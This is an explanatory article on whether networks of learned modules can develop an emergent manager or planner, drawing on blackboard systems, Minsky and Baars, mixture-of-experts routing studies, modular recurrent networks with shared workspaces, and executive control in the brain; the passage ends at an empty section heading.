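# Can a network of learned modules develop its own manager or planner?

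## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Many computer systems, and the brain on most accounts, consist of specialised parts that run at the same time and exchange information. In a system that has learned its behaviour, such a part is called a module. A manager is a process that chooses what other parts do, and in what order, to reach a goal. The question is whether a collection of modules can develop a manager, or begin to plan ahead, when nobody built in a component for either job. Researchers call such a manager or planner emergent, meaning that it arose from training or interaction. If this happens, a system's design is a poor guide to whether it contains a planner, and researchers have to examine the trained system to find out.

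A dozen programs can work together to turn a recording of speech into a sentence, usually the right one, without any of them being in charge. One program cuts the sound into short segments and writes them on a shared blackboard. Another starts whenever new segments appear and adds guesses at syllables. A dictionary program turns each syllable into about fifty candidate words, other programs string words into phrases, and one more rates the credibility of every guess on the board. No program calls another. Each becomes ready to act when the contents of the board satisfy its condition.

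Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie-Mellon University, worked this way but without one of the components. It correctly interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences with a vocabulary of about a thousand words, according to Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, called it the first blackboard system and dated its development to 1971–1976.

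### Coordinating, planning and managing

Someone who says that such a system "runs itself" could mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The modest claim is that the modules coordinate, meaning that what each one does depends on what the others have done, and that this improves the joint result. The programs around the blackboard coordinate, since the word-guesser works from what the syllable-guesser wrote. This kind of coordination doesn't require any part of the system to represent the future.

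Saying that the system plans is a stronger claim. Planning means forming possible future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. Saying that one process manages the others is stronger still. Even if the system as a whole looks ahead, it has a manager only if an identifiable process, smaller than the whole, determines which other parts act and in what order, in pursuit of a goal.

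Each claim requires stronger evidence than the one before it, but the later claims don't strictly imply the earlier ones. A network could plan without a manager if many local parts each extended their own stretch of the plan and no part directed the rest. A manager can also work without planning, if it only picks the next step that looks most useful. So convincingly demonstrating one doesn't establish the other.

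### A test for planning

Planning has the most usable test of the three ideas. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) needed one for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* because the existing definitions didn't fit the system they wanted to study. Classical AI treats planning as searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. Neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward, planning usually means consulting an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond. The standard example is the game-playing program MuZero, which runs a hand-written search procedure over a learned model of the game. The reinforcement learning definition rules out planning in any system without an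 explicit world model, so it decides in advance whether such a system could learn to plan.

Bush and colleagues therefore dropped the demand for an explicit model and kept the rest. They count a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and a system as planning if it meets these conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method;
- the plans influence what it does.

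Each condition excludes some systems. A system that has memorised a good response to each situation doesn't form plans. One that produces a single sequence of actions and follows it regardless of where it leads has a plan but doesn't evaluate it. A system might also form and evaluate a plan but then act from an unrelated habit, so that the plan has no effect on what it does.

The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes systems that use a world model during training to improve their habits and then act on habit alone. Clever behaviour isn't sufficient evidence either, because a large stock of learned rules of thumb can look like foresight in the situations someone happens to test. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside their system, a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Evaluation is probably the hardest condition to test. As a sign of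 it, they looked for the network avoiding a bad plan or replacing it with a better one, and judging that takes more interpretation than measuring whether a plan exists.

### Where a manager could come from

Hearsay-II did have a manager, a scheduler that the picture above leaves out and that the designers wrote by hand. They needed it because at any moment there were many rival guesses about what the speaker had said, and each could prompt several further actions, so the number of possible actions grew very quickly. For each waiting action, the scheduler received the guesses that had triggered it and a rough description of the change it would probably make to the board. It used these and the general state of the board to estimate how much the action would help with recognising the whole utterance, then ran the action that scored highest. Erman and colleagues could still say truthfully that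 no central sequencing mechanism activated the programs, because the board determined which programs were ready to act and the scheduler only chose among those. The scheduler evaluated single actions, never sequences of them, so it did not plan in Bush and colleagues' sense.

The easiest kind of manager to explain is one that the designer built. A less clear-cut case is one where the designer supplies a component wired to control the others, and training determines how it uses that control. For example, many large language models contain a router, a component that learns to decide which modules receive an input. The router's rule is learned, but it is unsurprising that something in the network does the routing, because the designers included a component for it.

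The remaining possibility, which makes the question hard, is that the design contains no component for managing the modules, but after training some pattern of activity does that job anyway. Evidence of a learned manager is much weaker support for this possibility if the architecture already included a component intended for the role.

The modules may be parts of one network or whole AI systems that send each other messages, so the question arises at two scales. At the larger scale, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that language models equipped with tools could, by interacting with each other, with people and with their surroundings, form a system with a kind of agency that its members lack. Agency here means roughly pursuing a goal and adjusting when circumstances change. The paper is a position paper from IBM Research that collects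 mechanisms by which this might happen from the literature of several fields. It gives a reason to look for such agency, but is much weaker evidence that anyone has found it.

The scales differ in ways that affect the evidence. Inside one network, a single training run usually adjusts all the parts together to improve one score. Separate systems may have been trained separately and may serve different users. They often exchange messages in plain language, which an observer can read directly, unlike the signals inside a network. Designers also commonly appoint an orchestrator, an AI system that assigns tasks to the others and combines their results. An orchestrator is a manager, but it isn't emergent because the designers appointed it.

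### Minsky's society and Baars's workspace

The idea of a mind without a boss is much older than current AI. Its best-known statement is *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. In the prologue, Minsky proposes to build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents, though "agent" now usually means a complete system that acts in the world. Minsky's agents are very small modules, which *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) puts on the scale of a simple subroutine in a computer program.

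Singh traces the theory to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. It used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's building blocks. No single method worked well by itself. For instance, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision without some knowledge of which shapes were likely. The usual view in the field at the time was different. In 1962 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had written that a problem solver should be "a single personality", carrying one context with it wherever it goes.

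Building blocks became the book's running example. In the section *The World of Blocks*, an agent named Builder makes towers by switching on other agents, such as Add, which switch on further agents to find a block, grasp it and move it. Minsky calls Builder an "agency" when it is viewed from outside, where it seems to know how to build towers, and an "agent" when it is viewed from inside, where there are only switches that turn each other on and off. He also insists that no agent may be intelligent, since otherwise the theory would just have hidden a little person in the machine, which philosophers call the homunculus problem.

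Builder is a manager, so Minsky's society isn't flat, which raises the question of where its managers come from. In an interview with Web of Stories, Minsky recalled that he and Papert saw early on that they would need "administrative theories" of how a mind regulates its many resources so that none of them dominates the rest. In the book, managers develop as the mind grows. Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, illustrates this with an experiment by Jean Piaget, in which young children think that there is more liquid after someone pours it into a taller, thinner glass. One agent, Tall, signals "more", while another, Thin, signals "less". The older child has acquired a middle-level manager, Appearance, which passes on a signal when only one of the two is active and sends nothing when both are. A second new manager, History, can then decide by what happened to the liquid rather than how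 it looks. On this account, the older child's advance comes from a new way of managing existing skills.

This is close to a direct "yes" to the question, at least for human minds, but the proposal doesn't explain how the groups are learned. Minsky points out that the grouping is critical, because putting Tall together with the wrong partner creates a new layer that makes the child's judgement worse. He says only that the process that chooses the groups must "somehow exploit relationships" among the agents' skills. Singh noted in 2003 that there had been few attempts to implement much of the theory, despite the book's popularity. It remains a clear hypothesis about how managers might develop, without a working system that demonstrates it.

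Two years after Minsky's book, the psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that has since also been used as a design for machines. A workspace is a shared channel of limited capacity that many modules can write to and read from. In passages quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), Baars describes many unconscious specialists in the nervous system that compete or cooperate for access to such a channel. A specialist that gains access can broadcast its message to all the others. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) contrasts the seven or so separate items that a person can hold in mind with the enormous joint capacity of the specialists, and compares consciousness to a bright spot on a stage in front of a large, dark audience.

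Baars took the architecture from computer science. The 1988 book cites the blackboard researchers, including Hearsay-II's designers, and the 1997 article credits groups led by Newell and Herbert Simon. An even earlier hint of the architecture is in *Pandemonium*, a 1959 design by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge in which "demons" competed with no hierarchy. *The conscious access hypothesis* quotes a remark by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", that what the demons shout to one another might correspond to the conscious part of thought.

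Baars and Minsky differ on management. *Mind the gap*, which compares the two, finds a less clear hierarchy among Baars's specialists than among Minsky's agents. In the 1988 text, Baars goes further and denies that a true distributed system has any central executive. Different processors may take the executive role for different jobs and hand it on to each other. He later added that the theatre "is not an executive" either, though executive systems in the brain may exert their control through it. A workspace therefore gives the modules a way to coordinate, and any manager would be something further that uses the workspace. Baars's version also allows the managing role to be temporary, so a search for one fixed part that is always in charge could miss such a manager.

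### Networks and how they learn

Minsky and Baars could only argue about this. With trained neural networks, researchers can check.

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. An input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines those numbers according to its weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are the network's activations, or internal activity. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

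Training usually works by gradient descent. The designer chooses a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's output is. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and the procedure moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. A computer repeats this step many times. The formula has no term for modules, plans or managers. If a trained network contains any that the designer built no slot for, they arose because the weights that implement them helped lower the loss, or came along with something else that did. The designer chose the loss and the layout of the layers, but may not know what arrangement training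 produced.

In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment, such as a game, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. Model-free reinforcement learning does this without giving the network an explicit model of how the environment responds. A model-free network that plans must therefore have developed its own way of predicting consequences, so these networks are good test cases.

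Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, so that, roughly,

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

where $x_\ell$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what that layer computes. One part of each layer, attention, also brings in information from the streams of other tokens. Because layers add to the stream and don't replace it, a late layer can use what a much earlier one wrote there. The likeness to a blackboard is obvious. Whether the stream behaves like Baars's narrow workspace is a separate matter, since a channel that every layer can use need not have a bottleneck or any competition for access.

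### Why decoding a plan is not enough

Suppose that a network does form plans. They would exist as patterns in its activations, and the usual tool for finding such patterns is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's internal activity. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer $k$ by multiplying the activations $g$ by a learned vector $w_k$:

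$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. If the concept is which way the player will move next from a given square, and the probe answers correctly on situations it didn't see in training, then the activations carry information about the player's future moves.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network has a plan and follows it. One reason is that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the answer. The network's input already contains a lot of information about what will happen next, and a classifier with enough capacity can learn to extract the answer from any faithful copy of that input. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their probes very small and by training comparison probes on the raw input. Only a clear advantage over the comparison probes suggests that the network itself has computed the concept.

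Even a perfect comparison leaves the other problem, that information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. A speedometer needle shows how fast a car is going, but pushing the needle won't speed the car up. The problem is especially likely with plans, because the future actions of anything that behaves in an orderly way can be predicted from its present state, whether or not it planned them.

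To find out whether the network uses what the probe decoded, researchers have to reach in and change it. A causal intervention alters internal activity to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. The simplest version adds the probe's own vector to the activations,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

which should push the network towards representing answer $k$. If the pattern really is part of a plan, the network should now act on the altered plan. The prediction has to be specific, because a large enough push in any direction will disrupt a network somehow. Bush and colleagues accordingly compared their interventions with random vectors of similar size.

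Ablation is the blunter method. Researchers remove or neutralise a component and see what the network can no longer do. This shows what the network depends on, but a component can be necessary without managing the others. A radio goes silent without its power supply, for example, but the power supply doesn't choose the programme. A null result is also ambiguous, because other components may take over from the missing one.

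It would be strong evidence of a manager if, with the suspected manager disabled, the other modules still did their own jobs when they received the right inputs, but at the wrong times or in the wrong order. Changing only the manager's goal should also make the same modules do something different, and do it competently.

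## How separate modules learn to coordinate

People wrote the rules that coordinated the programs around Hearsay-II's blackboard. A neural network has to learn the equivalent of those rules through training. Researchers have tried several designs, which differ mainly in how a module gets its turn and how its results reach the others. In each design, people supply the modules and the connections between them, and gradient descent determines how the modules use those connections.

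### Routing in a mixture of experts

Most large language models now use a mixture of experts. An ordinary transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks side by side, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and uses four per layer for each token. Such a model can have a very large number of weights but need little compute to run, because each token uses only a small fraction of them.

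The router's input is the token's current vector $x$. In the standard formula, which Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) set out in *RouterInterp*, the router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$ to get a score $h_i$ for each of the $N$ experts, and then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$h = W_r x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(h_j)}$$

Only the $k$ experts with the largest weights run. If $\mathcal{T}$ is that set, and $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ computes from the vector, the layer's output is

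$$y = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The layer adds $y$ to the residual stream. Experts in the same layer do not communicate with each other. They affect later experts only through the stream, since $y$ changes the vector that the next layer's router scores.

Left alone, this kind of training tends to go wrong. If the router happens to favour an expert early on, that expert gets more updates and improves, so the router favours it more, until a few experts do nearly all the work. Uneven use also slows the computation down, because the experts usually sit on different processors. Designers therefore add a second term to the loss, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write as

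$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average weight the router gives it. If each token goes to a single expert, the term equals 1 when all the experts get the same number of tokens and rises to $N$ when one expert gets all the tokens and all the weight.

How the balancing term is computed has a large effect on whether experts specialise. Training software usually computes it separately for each micro-batch, the handful of texts that one group of processors handles at a time. If those texts are all computer code, the term pushes the router to spread code evenly over every expert. Qiu and colleagues instead computed the term over the whole batch, so that the experts' load had to balance only across the overall mixture of texts. With this change, a model with 3.4 billion parameters scored 43.5 percent on MMLU,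 a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, up from 41.6 percent. Its experts also began to differ by subject. Under the usual method, no expert's selection frequency went above 0.15 on code or mathematics, while under the new one many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

In a control experiment, computing the term on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, worked almost as well as using the whole batch. This suggests that the improvement came from the variety of the tokens, not their number. Switching to the new method a tenth of the way through training gave only about half the improvement in prediction that using it throughout did, so routers' choices seem to become fixed early.

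### What the experts specialise in

Recent studies mostly find that an expert network specializes in something narrower than a whole field such as medicine or law. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) collected the texts on which each expert contributed most to the residual stream and had a language model describe what the expert was doing. A second language model used the description to pick out texts on which the expert was active. It scored above 0.8 out of 1 for most of the hundreds of experts studied. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and another fills in the rules of role-playing games.

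The descriptions also worked on new sentences. For each of 30 experts, the team wrote sentences that should trigger it and named a word that it should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it unselected 80 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but it is weaker than an ablation because the team calculated the contributions without removing any experts.

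Each expert seems to handle a collection of narrow and largely unrelated things rather than one job, according to Lasy and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into thousands of fine-grained features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then grouped the features by meaning. An expert's features should all fall in one group if it has a single subject, and in about 17 groups if they are assigned at random. In gpt-oss-20b the average was 11.3, so an expert's features have a little more in common than chance would give. The proposed reason for the mix is that unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other.

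Part of this disagreement may come from the methods. Herbst and colleagues started from the texts where an expert contributes most, while Lasy and colleagues started from what predicts that the router will pick it. Both descriptions could be accurate if an expert does one thing strongly and many others weakly. Neither supports the idea that experts specialize by subject, with one for medicine and another for law.

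It is also unclear how much purpose anyone can read into routing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) took solutions that 60 different models wrote to 30 competition mathematics questions, and recorded which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same question written by different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, which is no more than solutions to different questions written by the same model.

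### Modules that compete for the input

Modules can also compete directly to be active, instead of being selected by a separate router. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) divided a recurrent network, which carries a state forward from one time step to the next, into several modules, each with its own state and weights. Each module is active only when the current input is relevant to it.

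One time step works as follows. The designers represent the input as a set of rows and add one extra row of zeros, which stands for "nothing", to make a matrix $X$. Module $k$ then uses its state $h_{t,k}$ to form a query, a vector that specifies what it is looking for. The network compares this query with a key computed from each row, and uses the matches to decide how much of each row the module would read:

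$$A_k = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_{t,k}W^q_k\,(XW^e)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)XW^v$$

The matrices $W$ are learned, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the same conversion of scores into weights that the router uses. This operation is attention. A module that finds nothing of interest puts most of its weight on the row of zeros. The network activates a fixed number of modules, those with the least weight on that row. The active modules update their states from what they read, and the others keep theirs exactly as they were. Finally, each active module reads from the states of all the modules, including the inactive ones. If $\tilde h_{t,k}$ is its updated state, then

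$$h_{t+1,k} = \tilde h_{t,k} + \sum_j a_{kj}V_j$$

where $V_j$ is the message computed from module $j$'s state, and the weight $a_{kj}$ again comes from matching a query with a key. The new states are the output of the step, and the rest of the network uses them to make a prediction or choose an action.

A module's chance of becoming active depends on its own history as well as on the input, and an inactive module works as a memory. The design did well on a task where this memory should help, in which the network saw a short sequence of characters, then 50 blank steps, and then had to reproduce the sequence. When Goyal and colleagues increased the blank period to 200 steps after training, the modular network still made essentially no errors, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, failed badly. Different modules were active during the blank period than while the characters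 were arriving, so some division of labour had developed.

Other results were less consistent. When the network read handwritten digits pixel by pixel at a higher resolution than in training, it got 73 percent right with four of its six modules active, but only 43 percent with five active. An LSTM of the same size got 52 percent. On Atari games, replacing an LSTM with the modular network improved scores overall. Without the competition for input, the modular network's scores were substantially lower, though still better than the LSTM's. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) still uses the general approach, with sparsely activated modules that communicate through attention.

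### A shared workspace with a few slots

The modules in that design communicate in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of modules. Two years later, in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) replaced the pairwise messages with a small shared memory modelled on Baars's theory. They tested it with recurrent modules and with transformers, where they treated each input position as a module.

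The workspace $M$ consists of a few slots, each holding a vector. The states of all the modules form the rows of a matrix $R$. In the writing phase, the slots supply the queries and the modules supply the keys and the content:

$$M \leftarrow \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{M\tilde W^q\,(R\tilde W^e)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)R\tilde W^v$$

In the stricter version, only the modules with the highest scores may write. In the broadcast phase, every module reads from every slot, whether or not it wrote anything:

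$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \sum_j s_{kj}\,\hat v_j$$

Here $\hat v_j$ is the content of slot $j$, and $s_{kj}$ is its weight for module $k$. Each module then updates its state, and the next step begins. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of modules if the number of slots is fixed.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose that there are four modules in a driving system: A tracks the lane, B steers, C detects loud sounds and D follows the route. To keep it simple, each state and each message is a single number, each slot accepts its two highest-scoring modules, and new content replaces the old entirely. (The real system blends new content with old.)

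| Module | Message | Score for slot 1 | Score for slot 2 | Weight in slot 1 | Weight in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.88 |
| D | 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

A and B win slot 1. Softmax gives A a weight of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73, so the slot contains $0.73\times4 + 0.27\times2 = 3.46$. C and D win slot 2, which contains $0.88\times10 + 0.12\times6 = 9.52$. The steering module, B, then reads from both slots. If its reading scores are 0 for slot 1 and 1 for slot 2, its weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and it receives about 7.9. Its state goes from 2 to about 9.9. Most of that change came from the sound detector, although B has no direct connection to the detector and lost the competition for slot 2, which carried the detector's message. The learned matrices produced scores that had this effect without any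 component choosing to alert the steering module.

In the 2021 experiments, the workspace helped most when its size suited the task. One experiment, on predicting the paths of bouncing balls, started from an existing modular network that used pairwise communication. The table shows how cleanly the network kept the balls apart in different modules (1 is perfect) and its prediction error.

| Communication | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
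|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Workspace, 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Workspace, 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Workspace, 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Workspace, 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| Workspace, 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

With two slots, the modules did worse than with no workspace, and with ten slots, most of the benefit disappeared. These results support the idea that a bottleneck can improve the division of labour, but a designer would have to find the right number of slots.

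The other results were positive but uneven. Transformers with a workspace learned to recognise equilateral triangles faster and more accurately than ordinary ones. On a task of finding a hidden object at the end of a video, the best workspace version was right 71.3 percent of the time and an ordinary transformer 70.8 percent, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the measurements. On pairs of Atari games, adding the workspace to the 2019 modules raised the median score by 13 percent on the first game and 11 percent on the second. The large language models that followed mostly kept pairwise attention and adopted mixtures of experts. The workspace experiments tested only designed workspaces, so they don't show whether a large language model could develop one without a designer's help.

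### When separate modules take on separate jobs

All these designs start with separate modules. *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested whether modules with separate wiring learn separate jobs, using a network small enough to control completely. It had two modules of 25 neurons, and each received a picture of one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even, or one of each. In the ideal division of labour, each module identifies its own digit and sends the other module a single bit, "odd" or "even".

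The experimenters varied $p$, the fraction of all possible connections between the modules that actually existed. A standard measure of structural modularity, $Q$, compares the connections inside modules with what chance would give. For this network it is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two modules with no contact. They measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a probe to read each digit from each module, they ablated one module at a time, and they checked which digit a module's activity followed more closely. The measures broadly agreed. Even with $Q$ above 0.4, which means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections existed, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections were left.

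Other kinds of scarcity also encouraged specialisation. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of cross-connections mattered most. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered more, and the modules began to divide the work once neither was large enough to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation also required a separable environment. It disappeared when the experimenters made the two digits match more often, because knowing one digit then revealed much about the other. Specialisation also changed from moment to moment, so a single measurement could be misleading. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules started to communicate.

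In some versions of the network, each module had its own output, and the more confident module's answer was used. As a side result, training often produced a simple hierarchy in these networks, with one module becoming what Béna and Goodman call the main decision-making module and the other supplying context. The experimenters wrote the rule for choosing between the outputs, but they did not assign the leading role to either module. The leading module only gave the answers, and nothing in the results suggests that it directed what the other one did.

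These are toy networks, and the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to language models, but the role of scarcity may. Herbst and colleagues compared 12 models and found that neurons inside experts responded to fewer unrelated concepts in models whose routers selected a smaller fraction of the experts. The models also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Is a router a manager?

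A router selects which modules act, and training determines how it selects them. It can do this without representing a goal or a future state, so a mixture-of-experts model has not necessarily learned a manager, which would work towards a goal.

The formula shows why. A router multiplies the current vector by a fixed matrix, so the same vector always produces the same choice, and it keeps no record of what it chose before. Wang and colleagues point out that similar vectors must therefore receive similar scores:

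$$\lVert W_r x_i - W_r x_j\rVert \le \lVert W_r\rVert\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

One study of mixture-of-experts models concludes that expert specialisation comes from how the network arranges its vectors rather than from the router itself. It also found that two prompts that activated nearly identical experts could lead to very different routing once the model began to write, and that the routing on the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge. Because every layer has its own router, a model has dozens of small selectors and no central one.

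Routers also rarely keep the same set of experts from one token to the next. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) reports that the set of active experts changed at 94 to 100 percent of tokens while three current models were generating text. This gives no sign that the routers have a goal, but it doesn't rule one out, because a good manager might need different experts at every token.

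A router could well choose experts that suit the model's goal, because the goal may be encoded in the token vectors it receives. By the later layers, a token's vector contains a great deal of context, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may partly encode what the model is about to write. But then the manager, if there is one, is whatever process forms the goal and writes it into the stream, and the router only selects experts to match. Like a router, Hearsay-II's scheduler ran whatever scored highest, but its scores estimated progress towards interpreting the utterance, and nobody has shown that a router's scores estimate anything like that.

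Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a manager among the experts instead. *The Illusion of Specialization* reports that in each layer a "standing committee" of two to five experts received up to 70 percent of the routing weight, whatever the subject of the question. Words such as "which" and "suppose" tended to activate its members, and the paper suggests that the committee acts as a "reasoning controller". Suppressing the committee in a single layer of one model cut that model's accuracy from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent. The committee therefore matters, but the experiment didn't compare it with random experts or other equally busy ones, so suppressing any heavily used component might do as much damage. The team also usually recorded routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions often end similarly, which could explain some of the overlap between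 subjects. The evidence fits a set of experts for common words and grammar at least as well as it fits a controller.

Shen and Henderson's own system gives an idea of what a router lacks. They added a controller to each layer of gpt-oss-20b that permits a set of 16 experts and keeps it until there is a good enough reason to change. The controller learns two estimates of future reward: $Q$, for continuing with the current set, and $V$, for the situation in general. Training makes a switch more likely only when

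$$Q - V + \eta < 0$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed cost of switching. On a set of mathematics problems, the switching rate fell from 59 to 4 percent of tokens, and accuracy fell from 71.5 to 64 percent. The controller takes account of its previous choice, and its scores concern the future, so it is much closer to a manager than a router is. But the designers built it for the purpose and chose its reward, which was to reproduce the original model's output. It is not an emergent manager.

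To show that an ordinary router manages anything, researchers would first need to find a goal that the model keeps representing over many tokens. They could then change that goal and see whether the model pursues the new one. However, the experts read the same vector as the router, so changing the goal in that vector could alter what the experts compute, even if the selection of experts made no difference. The cleanest test would give the altered vector to the router alone and the original vector to the experts. If the model still pursued the new goal, the selection would be causing the change. Researchers would also need to compare the effect with that of equally large random changes to the routing. A positive result would show planning as well as management only if the choice of experts also depended on a prediction of what each choice would lead to.

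## Executive control in the brain

The brain is the usual evidence that a parallel network can plan and direct itself. Its billions of neurons work at the same time, and no engineer assigned any of them to run the others, yet people can make plans. Neuroscientists call this ability executive control or cognitive control, which means regulating thought and action to suit a goal, especially against habit or distraction. The example's relevance to artificial networks depends on whether the brain really contains a manager, and on how much of that manager is learned rather than evolved.

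### The homunculus problem

When someone ignores a ringing phone to finish adding up a bill, saying that an executive in the brain keeps their attention on the bill doesn't explain how they do it. The executive would itself have to know the goal, recognise that the phone doesn't matter and decide what to do about it, and those are the abilities that need explaining. A second executive inside the first would need the same abilities. This is the homunculus problem, which Minsky tried to avoid by allowing no intelligent agents in his society of mind.

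In psychology, Alan Baddeley's 1986 model of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, had stores for the information and a separate "central executive" to process it. Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021), in *A new era for executive function research*, call such an executive "all-powerful but ill-defined" and list explaining control without one among the field's hardest problems. *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* replaces the central executive with three interacting components.

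Dividing the executive into simpler parts stops the regress, as long as no part needs the intelligence of the whole. A complete account must explain both how the parts select the right action and how they learned which action is right. Many theories explain the selection but not the learning.

### Competing routines and a supervisor

The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed an influential modular account in 1980. Its basic unit is the schema, a learned sequence of thoughts or actions, such as washing up or driving home. Control works in these steps:

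1. Something the person perceives, or the output of another schema, activates one or more schemas.
2. Related schemas inhibit each other, so a strongly active one weakens its rivals.
3. A schema whose activation reaches a threshold runs.
4. If the situation is new, or habit would give the wrong result, a separate supervisory attentional system adds activation to some schemas or takes it from others, and the competition continues with the changed values.

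Norman and Shallice called this competition "contention scheduling". It is fast and automatic, and it handles most of daily life without the supervisory system, which is slow and deliberate.

Suppose a driver means to stop at a shop on the way home. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a familiar junction gives the schema "turn left for home" an activation of 8 and "turn right for the shop" an activation of 5. If each schema subtracts half its own activation from the other, the totals are 5.5 and 1, and the driver goes home. If the supervisory system first adds 6 to the shop schema, the totals become 2.5 for home and 7 for the shop, and the driver turns right. The supervisory system affects the driving only by changing the schemas' activations. If it lapses, the driver arrives home without the shopping, which psychologists call a capture error.

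The supervisory system is a manager. This account needs a homunculus only for non-routine behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the supervisory system determines which schema to favour.

According to the review *Executive Functioning in Schizophrenia*, Shallice suggested that the supervisory system may be in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. Damage there has roughly the effect the theory predicts. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* summarises evidence that patients tend to fall back on actions they perform often and neglect instructions or goals that call for something else. In one set of experiments, patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, had trouble finding their way to new destinations, and when they failed, they often ended up at familiar ones.

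A disabled manager would be expected to produce this pattern, in which the modules still work but at the wrong times. No one has comparable evidence for the routers in a mixture of experts. The patients may, however, have lost their record of the goal rather than whatever acts on it, because prefrontal neurons also encode goals and instructions. The clinical results also vary. One group of patients with frontal damage needed extra moves and made more errors on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle with coloured balls on pegs, while another group was slower but not significantly worse. The first group was older and had lost larger areas of tissue, which may account for the difference.

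### Control without a controller

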